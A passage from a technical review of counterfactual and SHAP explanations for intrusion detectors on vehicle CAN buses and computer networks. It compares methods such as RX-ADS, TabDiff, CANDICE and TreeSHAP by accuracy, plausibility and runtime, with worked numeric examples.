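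An attribution divides the detector's output among the features, whereas a counterfactual gives one set of feature changes that would have reversed the detector's decision. The two methods can identify different features.

SHAP values do not show whether a counterfactual has to change one feature or several. Suppose an output above 0.5 raises the alarm. The flooding detector in the LIME section reacts to either the identifier 000h or a very short interval, and SHAP gives each of them 0.40. Changing only one leaves the output at 0.95, so a counterfactual has to change both. For the forged engine message in the SHAP section, the identifier has a Shapley value of 0.30 and the interval 0.50, but replacing either one with a normal value brings the output below 0.5, so either replacement alone is a valid counterfactual.

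A feature that stays the same in a counterfactual may therefore still matter. Wachter and colleagues make this point about discrimination. If a counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant.

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) turns the idea into two tests. A feature's value was necessary for the verdict if changing that feature alone can reverse it. The value was sufficient if no change to the other features can reverse the verdict. In the flooding example, either sign is sufficient, so neither is necessary.

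### How RX-ADS detects an attack

Wickramasinghe, Marino and colleagues (2022), in *RX-ADS*, divide the traffic into time windows, each of which shares half its length with the next. They then describe each window with a few statistics:

- the number of messages, of different identifiers and of different data lengths
- the shortest, longest and mean interval between messages
- the number of messages with identifier 000h
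- on some recordings, how quickly ECUs reply to requests and how many requests get no reply

The method can also use average signal values from the data bytes, but these were not used in the published tests. The tested detector therefore cannot detect forged speed values sent at the normal message rate.

The paper gives the best window lengths as 0.03 to 0.05 "milliseconds". The intended unit is almost certainly seconds, because two CAN frames cannot arrive within 0.05 ms at 500 kbit/s.

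An autoencoder with residual connections learns to rebuild normal windows. If R(x) is the rebuilt version of window x, the reconstruction error is

J(x) = ‖x − R(x)‖²

and the alarm goes off when J(x) reaches a threshold. The 2022 preprint sets this threshold so that 99.9999% of the training windows stay within it. In the journal version, Wickramasinghe, Marino and colleagues (2023) give 99.9%. With 40 ms windows, the detector judges 50 windows per second, so the first figure would mean one false alarm in about five and a half hours and the second about three per minute. Both versions report identical scores for RX-ADS, so one of the two percentages may be a misprint.

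### The search for the nearest normal window

For a flagged window x, RX-ADS looks for the window x″ that solves

minimise ‖x − x″‖²
subject to J(x″) ≤ threshold and x_min ≤ x″ ≤ x_max

The limits x_min and x_max are the lowest and highest values of each feature in the training data. A bar chart shows the difference x − x″ for each feature, and the researchers treat a longer bar as a larger contribution to the alarm. Combining the differences over many windows gives a profile of each attack.

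Neither version names the search algorithm. Three of the same researchers had published a similar method for ordinary computer networks, and RX-ADS probably follows it. Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*, move the condition on the verdict into the objective. Adapted to an autoencoder, the search would minimise

α I(x″) J(x″) + ‖x − x″‖²

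where I(x″) is 1 while the window still raises the alarm and 0 once it does not, and α sets the weight of the first term. The program would work as follows:

1. Start from the flagged window.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective.
3. Move all the features a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, and keep them within the training limits.
4. Stop reducing the reconstruction error once the alarm disappears.

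The result lies just inside the boundary between normal and anomalous, not at a typical normal window.

Minimising the squared distance favours many small changes over one large one. Suppose a total change of 0.4 could come from either one feature or two. Changing one feature by 0.4 gives a squared distance of 0.4² = 0.16, while changing two by 0.2 each gives only 0.08. Wickramasinghe and colleagues assume that an anomaly affects a limited number of features, which keeps the bar chart readable, but their objective does not limit how many features change.

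In *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues (2025) tested counterfactual searches on 11 signals from a truck, looking for faults rather than attacks. An ordinary gradient search changed 99% of the signals and reversed the detector's verdict in 93% of cases. When they allowed changes only to signals with large reconstruction errors, the search changed 17% of the signals and succeeded in 99% of cases. On a water pump test rig, the same restriction lowered the success rate from 72% to 67%.

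Wickramasinghe and colleagues do not report the time per explanation or the hardware. Their networks have only 9 or 17 input features, so a single step should be quick, but Srinivasan and colleagues ran 75,000 steps. *Explainable Anomaly Detection* (2024) mentions another counterfactual search on an autoencoder that was too slow for real-time use.

### Detection scores on two cars

The OTIDS recordings come from a Kia Soul and, unlike the other public datasets, contain remote frames, which one ECU sends to request data from another. RX-ADS and HIDS, a histogram-based detector that needs labelled examples of each attack, both classified all the normal, flooding and fuzzing windows correctly. The study did not test the impersonation attack in OTIDS, which would have been harder to detect from message statistics.

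On Car-Hacking, the study tested flooding and fuzzing but not the spoofing of engine speed and gear. It compared RX-ADS with HIDS and with GIDS, a neural network that also trains on normal traffic only. The journal version adds two standard anomaly detectors:

| Detector | F1, flooding | F1, fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| RX-ADS | 99.67 | 99.51 |
| HIDS | 98.06 | 97.18 |
| GIDS | 95.42 | 98.39 |
| Local outlier factor | 96.46 | 97.71 |
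| One-class support vector machine | 67.64 | 75.63 |

The F1 score listed for GIDS on flooding attacks does not match its listed precision of 96.8 and recall of 99.6, which give 98.2. RX-ADS would still rank first with GIDS at 98.2, but the comparison is rough because HIDS classifies groups of a fixed number of messages instead of fixed time windows, and Wickramasinghe and colleagues trimmed the attack recordings before using them. *A Comprehensive Guide to CAN IDS Data* (2020) calls the lack of comparability between CAN detectors a troubling trend.

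The researchers also used the attack recordings to adjust RX-ADS's threshold. Windows between injected messages contained no forged traffic but still looked abnormal, so the researchers raised the threshold until the detector accepted them. The paper does not mention a similar adjustment for the one-class support vector machine, which flagged practically every window in the flooding recording, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 51%.

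For the windows without forged messages, the counterfactuals showed longer intervals, fewer identifiers and fewer data lengths than in the normal recordings. An engineer could see from this that the detector was reacting to the aftermath of the attack.

### The features that changed, and the check against expert knowledge

The table shows how the attack windows differed from their counterfactuals, according to the researchers' description:

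| Feature | OTIDS, flooding | OTIDS, fuzzing | Car-Hacking, flooding | Car-Hacking, fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with 000h | More | No clear increase | More | No increase |
| Messages with identifiers unseen in training | Not used | Not used | Many more | More |
| Different identifiers | Fewer | Fewer | Few | More |
| Total messages | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Mean interval between messages | Not discussed | Not discussed | Longer | Longest |
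| Requests without a reply | Many more | More | Not used | Not used |

For OTIDS fuzzing, the paper's text rules out an increase in 000h messages, although its summary table lists one for both attacks.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues compared these patterns with published descriptions of the attacks and concluded that they matched expert knowledge. They have not yet tested the explanations with experts, but plan to do so at an electric vehicle charging station. The comparison is also partly circular, because they chose the features from the same kind of literature, so almost any feature the search could change was already a known sign of an attack.

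Two opposite results also passed the check. Fuzzing lowers the number of different identifiers on OTIDS but raises it on Car-Hacking, and the paper finds support in the literature for both. The recordings may really differ in this way, but random identifiers should normally raise the number.

The lower message count during flooding is even harder to explain. The dataset's page, *car hacking dataset*, gives a rate of about 3,300 messages per second for the attack, which alone exceeds the newer Hyundai's normal traffic. A flooded window should therefore contain more messages at shorter intervals.

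The actual flooding may have been lighter. *AI-Driven Intrusion Detection Systems (IDS) on the ROAD Dataset* (2024) reports that each attack file has about 4 million messages, of which 13% to 16% are injected. With 300 attacks of 3 to 5 seconds each, that is only 350 to 710 injected messages per second. But even a light flood adds messages, so the total can fall only if more genuine messages go missing than are injected.

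Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute the drop to collisions and delays. They also trimmed the attack recordings because they found large gaps in them, and any remaining gaps would also lengthen the intervals. The explanation may therefore be faithful to a detector that has learned to recognise a flaw in the recordings.

The training limits raise another doubt about faithfulness. Messages with unseen identifiers by definition never occur in the training data, so the feature for them has lower and upper limits of zero. Every counterfactual must therefore set it to zero, even if it has no effect on the autoencoder's output. The same applies to 000h if normal traffic never contains it. These bars would appear in the chart for any flooding attack. Setting only one of these features to zero and running the detector again would show whether that feature affects the result.

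### A flooded window in numbers

This example uses invented values and a much simpler detector than RX-ADS. A 40 ms window normally contains about 80 messages, with a mean interval of 0.50 ms. An attacker sends 133 messages with identifier 000h during one window. The bus can carry about 160 messages in that time, so only 27 genuine ones get through, and the mean interval drops to 0.25 ms.

The autoencoder rebuilds every window as the typical normal one. To put the features on a similar scale, the detector divides the counts by 200 and the interval by 1 ms. The reconstruction error of the flooded window is

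(80/200)² + (133/200)² + 0.25² = 0.66

The threshold is 0.0009, which covers nearly all normal windows. A few unusual ones in the training data had as few as 70 or as many as 90 messages, so the search may use any value in that range. It finds this counterfactual:

| Feature | Flooded window | Rebuilt window | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 160 | 80 | 85.1 |
| Messages with 000h | 133 | 0 | 0 |
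| Mean interval | 0.25 ms | 0.50 ms | 0.484 ms |

Its error is exactly 0.0009, so the alarm disappears. The search stops as soon as the detector accepts the result, so without the training limits it would have left about five 000h messages in the window.

### Why no vehicle could send this window

A bus cannot carry 85.1 messages. The count and the mean interval also contradict each other. The mean interval multiplied by the number of gaps between messages equals the time from the first message to the last. Here that comes to 40.7 ms, but it cannot exceed 40 ms.

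The alarm returns when the window is corrected to have a whole number of messages and a matching mean interval. With 85 messages spread over 40 ms, the mean interval is 0.471 ms and the error rises to 0.0015, above the threshold. The closest possible window that raises no alarm has 83 messages and a mean interval of 0.482 ms. Marino and colleagues round categories such as the network protocol during the search, so that the detector evaluates the rounded values. Rounding the message counts in the same way would remove the fraction but would not make the count and interval consistent.

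Other CAN features also depend on each other. The number of 000h messages cannot exceed the total, and the mean interval must lie between the shortest and the longest. In a detector that reads data bytes, a new wheel speed also requires a new check value, and the message counter must continue from the previous frame. RX-ADS avoids these data-byte constraints in its tests only because it ignores the data bytes. Its limits apply to each feature separately, so they cannot enforce any of these relationships. The windows also overlap, so a real change to one window would alter its neighbours.

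Buliga and colleagues treat compliance with such rules as a sixth property. In their tests on business processes, an ordinary search that rewarded compliance produced counterfactuals that followed the rules in 80% to 99% of cases on average. When they allowed only changes that cannot break a rule, every counterfactual complied. Their rules concern the order of events, and they leave numerical rules to future work. For CAN, a program could add, remove or delay individual messages and recompute the features each time. Counts and intervals would then always agree, but the search could no longer rely on simple gradients.

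Even an impossible counterfactual gives an engineer correct information about the detector. In this example, the detector accepts 85.1 messages at an interval of 0.484 ms, so it has not learned how count and interval depend on each other. The engineer could drop one of the two features or train the detector differently.

However, the counterfactual is a poor guide to the attack. A reader might infer from it that removing 75 messages would have restored normal traffic, but the attacker sent 133. Deleting all 133 would leave only 27 messages and raise the error from 0.66 to 1.03, because the genuine messages that the flood displaced would still be missing. The counterfactual also contains only totals, so an automatic response could not use it to decide which messages to block.

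The same search can help an attacker. Wachter and colleagues note that researchers already use it to fool image classifiers, where it is called "adversarial perturbation". An attacker needs a window that real messages can produce, so an engineer testing for weak spots should enforce the CAN rules but remove the training limits. In the example, this test would show that an attacker could add three 000h messages per window, or 75 per second, without raising an alarm.

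## How long counterfactual search takes on network traffic

The RX-ADS study does not report how long it takes to find a counterfactual, and the most detailed timings come from ordinary computer networks. In *Tabular Diffusion Based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025) compared eight methods, including two of their own, on three public datasets of attacks on such networks.

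Each record in these datasets is a flow, which summarises all the packets in one connection between two computers. Its features include the duration, the number of packets and the bytes per second. None of the data come from a vehicle, although RX-ADS also describes traffic with counts and intervals. The detector is a small neural network that classifies each flow as benign or an attack.

### Where each method searches

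- **Wachter** is the gradient search from the previous section. Each step needs only one pass forwards and backwards through the detector.
- **DiCE** changes features at random and keeps the results that reverse the verdict. It can take a long time if few random changes succeed.
- **FACE** connects similar recorded flows to each other and looks for a short path from the flagged flow to a benign one. It is slow because it has to compare large numbers of recorded flows.
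- **CCHVAE** compresses the flagged flow with a variational autoencoder and tries random points near the compressed version. It widens the search until a decoded point passes as benign, which may take many rounds.
- **VCNet** also uses a variational autoencoder, but one that learns together with the detector and takes the target verdict as an extra input. It encodes the flagged flow once and decodes it with the label "benign", so there is no search.
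- **SCD**, **TabDiff** and **TabDiff-distill** use diffusion, which builds the counterfactual by removing noise in many small steps. *Diffusion-Guided Counterfactual Generation for Model Explainability* introduced SCD, and the two TabDiff versions are the new proposals.

### How the diffusion method works

A diffusion model learns to repair data that someone has deliberately damaged. During training, a program adds a little noise to real flows in each of 2,500 steps, until only noise remains. After t steps, a numerical feature that started as x₀ has the value

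xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

where ε is random noise and ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. A category, such as the protocol, can't take a fractional value. It stays the same with probability ᾱₜ and is otherwise redrawn at random from all the categories. A neural network learns to reverse these steps.

To explain an alarm, TabDiff uses the trained network as follows:

1. It adds noise to the flagged flow.
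2. It removes a little of the noise with the network.
3. It computes a loss with two parts, one for how far a classifier's output is from "benign" and one for the total absolute difference from the flagged flow.
4. It moves the features a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

The network makes the result more like realistic traffic, while the loss moves it towards a benign classification and keeps it close to the original flow. The method can produce several counterfactuals for the same alarm by starting from different noise.

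Running 2,500 steps takes several seconds, so Galwaduge and Samarabandu trained a second network to do two of the first network's steps in one. They repeated this until 250 steps were enough, which produced the distilled version, TabDiff-distill.

### Times and quality

All the tests ran on a computer with one Nvidia RTX 2080, a desktop graphics card. Each test used 1,000 attack flows, and the results are averages over five runs. The three numbers in each cell are for the datasets UNSW-NB15 (34 features), CIC-DDoS-2019 (32 features) and CIC-IDS-2017 (49 features), in that order.

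| Method | Time (s) | Flows with a valid counterfactual (%) | Features changed | Log-LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 0.04 / 0.008 / 0.01 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 6.5 / 6.3 / 32.9 | 1.25 / 0.72 / 0.57 |
| DiCE | 2.1 / 2.8 / 35.9 | 99 / 4 / 100 | 33.2 / 3.8 / 3.6 | 6.82 / 0.74 / 0.15 |
| FACE | 396 / – / – | 0 / – / – | 1.0 / – / – | 1.21 / – / – |
| CCHVAE | 24.4 / – / – | 0 / – / – | 20.1 / – / – | 1.34 / – / – |
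| VCNet | 0.000004 / 0.000005 / 0.000004 | 97 / 97 / 93 | 34.0 / 20.2 / 30.0 | 1.59 / 1.05 / 0.40 |
| SCD | 3.0 / 8.1 / 3.7 | 80 / 100 / 100 | 22.6 / 21.0 / 38.4 | 0.26 / 0.38 / 0.39 |
| TabDiff | 6.2 / 15.6 / 6.8 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 19.5 / 22.6 / 34.1 | 0.12 / 0.12 / 0.19 |
| TabDiff-distill | 0.92 / 1.65 / 0.54 | 100 / 99 / 100 | 17.9 / 16.3 / 30.7 | 0.68 / 0.15 / 0.53 |

Log-LOF measures plausibility by comparing how isolated a counterfactual is with how isolated its neighbours are. A lower value means the counterfactual looks more like real data. A dash means the method was too slow to test on that dataset.

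Distillation made TabDiff 7 to 13 times faster, but fewer of its counterfactuals were valid, meaning that they changed the classifier's prediction. On CIC-DDoS-2019, the average number of valid counterfactuals per group fell from 8.9 to 3.9, apparently out of ten.

The zero success rates for Wachter, FACE and CCHVAE are suspicious. FACE should return only flows that the detector already accepts, so it should almost never fail. The gradient search that Srinivasan and colleagues ran on sensor data succeeded in most cases. The failures may therefore come from the settings or the software, and Wachter's short runtimes measure only how quickly it failed.

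A low log-LOF does not guarantee that a flow is possible. Galwaduge and Samarabandu list five sample counterfactuals for one attack in the CIC-DDoS-2019 dataset, and the detector accepts three of them as benign. One of these three has a single packet and a maximum packet length of zero, yet a total length of 77,926 bytes.

### One alarm and the vehicle's time budget

The study defines the time as the seconds needed to generate one explanation, or one group of explanations if the method produces several. VCNet's 4 to 5 microseconds must be an average over many flows, because starting a computation on a graphics card usually takes longer than that alone. If the card processed all 1,000 flows in one batch, the batch took 4 to 5 ms, and explaining a single alarm could take almost as long.

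For FACE, the paper's text gives more than five minutes per explanation, which is consistent with the 396 seconds in the table. But at that rate, five runs of 1,000 flows would have taken about 23 days, so the 396 seconds may be the time for a whole run rather than for one explanation.

The diffusion times are less ambiguous because the steps have to run one after another, so one flow takes nearly as long as a large batch. The reported times work out to 2 to 7 ms per step, which is plausible for a small network on this card.

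The next table treats each time as the time to explain one alarm, with VCNet's converted as described, and compares it with the Hyundai's rate of 2,181 messages per second. The comparison only illustrates the scale, because the times come from a desktop computer processing computer-network flows.

| Method | Time for one alarm | CAN messages arriving meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| VCNet | up to 5 ms | up to 10 |
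| TabDiff-distill | 0.5–1.7 s | 1,200–3,600 |
| DiCE | 2.1–36 s | 4,700–78,000 |
| SCD | 3.0–8.1 s | 6,600–17,600 |
| TabDiff | 6.2–15.6 s | 13,600–33,900 |
| FACE | 6.6 min | 863,000 |

Only VCNet would fit within the 10 ms available for an automatic response, and it would leave 5 ms for detection. However, a carmaker could not add VCNet to an existing detector, because the two have to be trained together. On UNSW-NB15, VCNet also changed all 34 features, so each counterfactual gives an example of benign traffic but does not show which differences mattered.

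TabDiff-distill is fast enough for a remote operator, at least on a desktop graphics card. However, its counterfactuals change about half of the features or more, which is a lot to read during an incident. Even the full version of TabDiff is fast enough for forensic analysis on a server.

### Turning many counterfactuals into filter rules

Galwaduge and Samarabandu also summarise many counterfactuals as a few rules that can filter traffic. The slow search then happens in advance, and checking a new flow takes only a handful of comparisons. They build the rules in five steps:

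1. Remove one type of attack from the training data and train the detector without it.
2. Check that the detector still recognises most of these attacks.
3. Generate several counterfactuals for each attack flow.
4. Train a decision tree to separate the attack flows from their counterfactuals.
5. Follow the branches that lead to groups with more than 90% counterfactuals, and write down the conditions along the way.

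They tested this on a flood of LDAP traffic, which abuses a protocol for looking up entries in a directory. One rule accepts a flow as benign if it meets all of these conditions:

- The forward headers total at most 205 bytes.
- At least one packet has an acknowledgement flag.
- The protocol number is above 3 and at most 11.
- No packet has a certain congestion flag.
- The variation in idle time is below a limit.

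The journal version, *Novel Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Intrusion Detection Using Diffusion Models* (2025), adds a filtering test. The rules from counterfactuals let none of the LDAP attack flows through, whereas a rule from ordinary training data let 4.9% through. The decision tree was trained on examples of this attack, although the detector was not. The test therefore shows how to block an attack after someone has collected examples of it, not how to block an unknown one.

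Such a rule can block legitimate traffic along with the attack, as the protocol condition shows. TCP, which most web traffic uses, has protocol number 6, and UDP, which the LDAP flood used, has number 17. Used alone, the protocol condition would block all UDP traffic, including most requests for internet addresses. The journal version notes that some rules slightly disrupt benign traffic and suggests choosing the most effective one.

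This division of work is attractive for vehicles. At 1.65 seconds per alarm, TabDiff-distill would process 1,000 recorded attacks on a server in less than half an hour. The manufacturer could then send the rules to its vehicles, where checking a rule would take far less than the 0.22 ms that a CAN frame occupies the bus. None of these studies tried this with CAN traffic.

However, a rule lacks much of the information that a counterfactual gives about a single alarm. Suppose a rule accepts a 40 ms window only if it contains 70 to 90 messages and fewer than five with identifier 000h. A window with 91 messages and a window with 133 flooding messages both break it. The rule gives the same limits for both, although the first is only one message over and the second would need a large change to be accepted.

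The rule also comes from the decision tree rather than the detector, so the detector may accept a window that the rule rejects, or raise an alarm about one that the rule accepts. An investigator who wants to know why the detector raised a particular alarm still needs to query the detector. The rules need replacing whenever the manufacturer updates the detector, because the old counterfactuals may no longer reverse its classifications.

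### CANDICE

*CANDICE* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector and an explanation method for general network traffic. Despite its name, it is unrelated to the CAN bus. The detector compresses each flow into eight numbers, which training encourages to vary independently. A classifier then labels the flow as benign or as a particular attack.

To explain an alarm, CANDICE minimises a loss with three parts:

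L = L_validity + 0.5 L_distance + 0.5 L_sparsity

The first part penalises the wrong verdict. The second is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features vary together. If packets and bytes usually rise together, raising only one counts as a larger change than raising both. The third is the sum of absolute changes, which again favours changing few features. CANDICE also keeps some features fixed, such as the protocol, and limits the others to a permitted range.

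The search takes up to 500 steps and stops as soon as it finds a valid counterfactual. CANDICE repeats it to get five counterfactuals per alarm, then ranks the features by how many of the five counterfactuals changed them. For an attack that hid data in encrypted address lookups, the top three features were flow duration, bytes sent and variation in packet length. All three were higher in the attack than in the counterfactuals, which fits a connection that carries hidden data.

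Li and colleagues timed each method on 2,500 flows and found that CANDICE was ten times as fast as SHAP. DeepAID, which uses the detector's gradients directly, was the fastest. The paper gives no absolute times in its text and does not name the hardware, so readers can't convert these results to seconds per alarm.

The number of steps gives a rough estimate of runtime. Five searches of 500 steps each need at most 2,500 passes through the detector, while KernelSHAP with its default settings, 46 features and 100 background rows would need 214,000. At the FPGA classifier's 0.25 ms per query, 2,500 passes would take about 0.6 seconds, plus the time to compute gradients.

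The method may need many more queries for some detectors. Li and colleagues say that it works without access to the detector's internals, but their optimiser, Adam, requires gradients. One of their detectors uses a random forest, which has no useful gradient. If the program estimates the gradient by changing each of the 46 features in turn, the maximum would rise to more than 115,000 queries. Li and colleagues do not explain how they handle this case.

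The counterfactual explanations also vary from run to run. For the neural-network classifier, on average 73% of the top ten features stayed the same between runs, compared with 57% for SHAP and 100% for DeepAID. With five counterfactuals, a feature's score can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so ties are likely and a small random change can decide which features make the top ten.

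Li and colleagues acknowledge that a separate search for every alarm may be too slow for busy networks. They suggest training a model to generate counterfactuals directly, which is essentially how VCNet works.

### Searching through sensor signals

Srinivasan and colleagues' truck data resemble X-CANIDS's input more than network flows do. Each input is a window of 64 samples from every sensor. The selective version of their search changes a signal only if its error exceeds a limit for more than 90% of the window. The limit is 75% of the 90th percentile of the errors.

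In one example, signal 7 had gone flat, although it normally follows signal 8 with a correlation of 0.99. The counterfactual restored the missing movement, and for faults of this type the median correlation rose to 0.93. A mechanic could conclude that the sensor for signal 7 is broken.

Srinivasan and colleagues do not report how long their search takes. On the X-CANIDS autoencoder, their 75,000 steps would take about 42 minutes at the 33.5 ms the Jetson needs for a small batch, and computing the gradients would add more. The search could probably stop much earlier. When it changes only selected signals, its objective has no distance term, so it keeps lowering the anomaly score after the alarm has disappeared. Stopping at that point would save time and keep the result closer to the original.

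Using the autoencoder's reconstruction as the counterfactual takes much less computation, because the detector has already produced it and no extra search is needed. In these tests, the detector always classified the reconstruction as normal. On the truck data, it was also slightly closer to the original than the result of the selective search, with an average distance of 0.140 compared with 0.156. Its disadvantage is that it changes every signal.

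On the water pump test rig, the selective search found a counterfactual for 68% of the true alarms and 68% of the false ones, so finding one does not show that an alarm is genuine.

### What to require of a repair

Ji, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *AR-Pro*, call a counterfactual a repair and define four properties that a good one should have. Their definitions apply to detectors whose anomaly score is a sum of scores for individual features, possibly with one extra term:

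s(x) = α₁(x) + … + αₙ(x) + β(x)

The total reconstruction error has this form, with the squared error of each feature as its score. Features above their own threshold form the suspect region. For a flagged input x_bad and its repair x_fix, the properties are:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Overall improvement | s(x_fix) < s(x_bad) |
| Similarity | Features outside the suspect region stay almost the same |
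| Local improvement | The score of the suspect region falls |
| No degradation | The score of the other features rises by no more than a set tolerance |

These requirements would rule out a repair that corrects a forged vehicle speed but distorts the steering angle. A program can check all four by running the detector once on the repair. However, overall improvement requires only a lower score, so a repair can meet all four requirements and still raise the alarm. A vehicle system would also need to check that the score is below the alarm threshold.

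AR-Pro generates repairs with a diffusion model. At each step, it adjusts the result to reduce violations of the four properties and copies the features outside the suspect region from the original, adding noise to match the current step. Ji and colleagues state that this does not guarantee that the repairs satisfy the properties. On data from three industrial systems, the detector accepted an average of 95% of the repairs as normal, compared with 3% for diffusion without this guidance.

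The median repair took 12.5 seconds with guidance and 10.9 seconds without it, on a server with three Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards. About 27,000 messages would arrive on the Hyundai bus in 12.5 seconds. An analyst could wait that long, but the method is far too slow for an automatic response.

A repair can have all four properties and still leave the forged value in place. In the earlier example, where normal data satisfy A + B = C, one of the autoencoders copies the forged C, so only A looks suspect. Changing A to its rebuilt value removes the whole error and leaves B and C untouched, but it alters a genuine reading to match the forged one.

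## What SHAP costs for tree-based detectors

The search methods in the previous section are slow because they rerun a model at every step. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, a faster method for detectors made of decision trees. It computes Shapley values directly from the structure of the trees, without sampling coalitions or querying the detector. Its computing time depends mainly on the size of the trees and can differ by a factor of several hundred between two detectors that are almost equally accurate.

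### How TreeSHAP works on a small tree

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Suppose a tree is trained on 1,000 CAN messages. It first tests whether the interval since the last message with the same identifier is below 1 ms. The interval is 1 ms or longer for 800 messages, which end in a leaf with an attack probability of 0.05. For the other 200 messages, the tree tests whether a data byte is above 200. Half of these messages end in a leaf with a probability of 0.25 and half in a leaf with 0.95.

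A forged message with a short interval and a byte of 255 gets 0.95. If a feature is absent from a coalition, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training messages:

- **Both absent:** 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.16
- **Only the interval present:** 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.60
- **Only the byte present:** 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23
- **Both present:** 0.95

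Averaged over the two orders in which the features can be added, the interval contributes 0.58 and the byte 0.21, which add up to the difference of 0.79 between the output and the baseline.

With many features, listing the coalitions would take too long, so TreeSHAP works through the leaves instead. Yang (2021), in *Fast TreeSHAP*, gives a formula for each leaf's contribution to feature i, which in simpler notation is

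v × (oᵢ − zᵢ) × Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × Πⱼ∈S oⱼ × Πⱼ∉S zⱼ

Here v is the leaf's output and d is the number of different features on the path to it. For each feature j, oⱼ is 1 if the message meets the path's conditions on that feature and 0 if it does not, while zⱼ is the share of training messages that met them. The sum runs over all sets S of the other features on the path. In the example, the leaves contribute:

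| Leaf | Output | Interval | Data byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long interval | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Short interval, low byte | 0.25 | +0.05 | −0.075 |
| Short interval, high byte | 0.95 | +0.57 | +0.285 |
| **Sum** | | **0.58** | **0.21** |

At each leaf, TreeSHAP can ignore features that are not on the path, because the leaf adds nothing to their SHAP values. On the way down the tree, it keeps one running total for each possible size of S, so it doesn't have to list the sets one by one. At the leaf, it removes each of the path's features from these totals in turn, which means looping over up to D sizes for each of up to D features, where D is the tree's depth.

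Tree SHAP computes one explanation in time proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the tree depth. The direct method takes time proportional to T × L × 2^M for M features. With 39 features, 2^M is about 550 billion, while D² is 400 for a tree of depth 20. Lundberg and colleagues explained a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

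### Exact values can still differ between identical detectors

TreeSHAP's values are exact, but they depend on how the tree represents absent features. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) reports that the version described above, path-dependent TreeSHAP, can give different explanations for equivalent trees.

In the example, suppose that 100 of the 800 messages with a long interval also have a high byte. A second tree could test the byte before the interval and still give every message the same output as the first tree. Its output would be 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.39 with only the interval present and 0.50 with only the byte present. The interval's Shapley value falls to 0.34 and the byte's rises to 0.45, so the top feature changes although the two detectors behave identically.

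Another version, interventional TreeSHAP, uses a background set, as KernelSHAP does. With the training messages as background, it assigns 0.475 to the interval and 0.315 to the byte for both trees. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions give different values whenever features are correlated. The interventional version takes longer with a large background set, which is one reason the path-dependent version is more common.

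### Measured times on CICIoT2023

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) gives the most detailed timings for intrusion detection. It uses the CICIoT2023 dataset, which contains traffic from 105 internet-connected devices, such as household gadgets, and covers 33 types of attack. None of the traffic comes from a vehicle. Each record has 39 features, including packet rate, header length and the time between packets.

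Of the records, 54.8% were exact copies of others. If copies of one record are in both the training and the test data, a detector can score well by memorising. Tolay therefore removed the duplicates and any records with the same features but different labels before splitting the data. This left 20.6 million records.

Tolay trained four models to separate benign from attack traffic: logistic regression, a single decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost. A random forest averages many trees, each trained on a random sample of the data, while XGBoost adds up small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Logistic regression raised a false alarm for 31% of benign records, and Tolay did not time its explanations. The three tree-based detectors were much better and nearly equal in accuracy:

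| | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 1 | 150 | 300 |
| Maximum depth | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| File size | 0.50 MB | 22.5 MB | 0.90 MB |
| F1, equal numbers of benign and attack records | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.984 |
| Benign records that raise an alarm | 0.97% | 0.23% | 0.46% |

These scores may partly reflect how the dataset was made. XGBoost's built-in ranking placed a feature called Number far above the rest. Number has a median of 10 in benign traffic and 100 in attacks. These round values look more like a setting for grouping packets than a trait of the attacks. Retraining XGBoost without Number lowered its F1 by at most 0.00003, so a top-ranked feature can be unnecessary. This test does not rule out a flaw in the dataset, because other features may reflect the same grouping.

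Tolay measured TreeSHAP on a Windows computer with an Intel Core 7 240H, a laptop processor with 10 cores. For 5,000 records, it took 700.759 seconds on the random forest and 1.471 seconds on XGBoost, a ratio of 476. The next table gives the time per explanation in milliseconds:

| Records explained together | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 126 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 129 | 0.95 |
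| 100 | 1.1 | 131 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 132 | 0.28 |
| 5,000 | 1.1 | 140 | 0.29 |

Only XGBoost benefits from large batches, probably because every call has a fixed overhead of a few milliseconds and the processor's cores can share a large batch. For a single alarm, the decision tree is the fastest. The figures for 5,000 records come from one run each, while those for 1 and 10 records summarise ten runs.

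Tolay also compared explanation time with prediction time. For a single record, an explanation took 25 times as long as a prediction for the decision tree, 9 times for the random forest and 12 times for XGBoost. For 5,000 records, the ratios were about 13,000, 28,000 and 358. They rise mostly because prediction takes less time per record in a batch. The forest classifies one record in 14 ms and 5,000 in 25 ms, whereas each explanation takes about as long in a batch as on its own. The ratios are therefore a poor basis for comparing detectors. In large batches, the decision tree has a much higher ratio than XGBoost, yet both explain a record in about a millisecond or less.

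### Why the random forest takes so much longer

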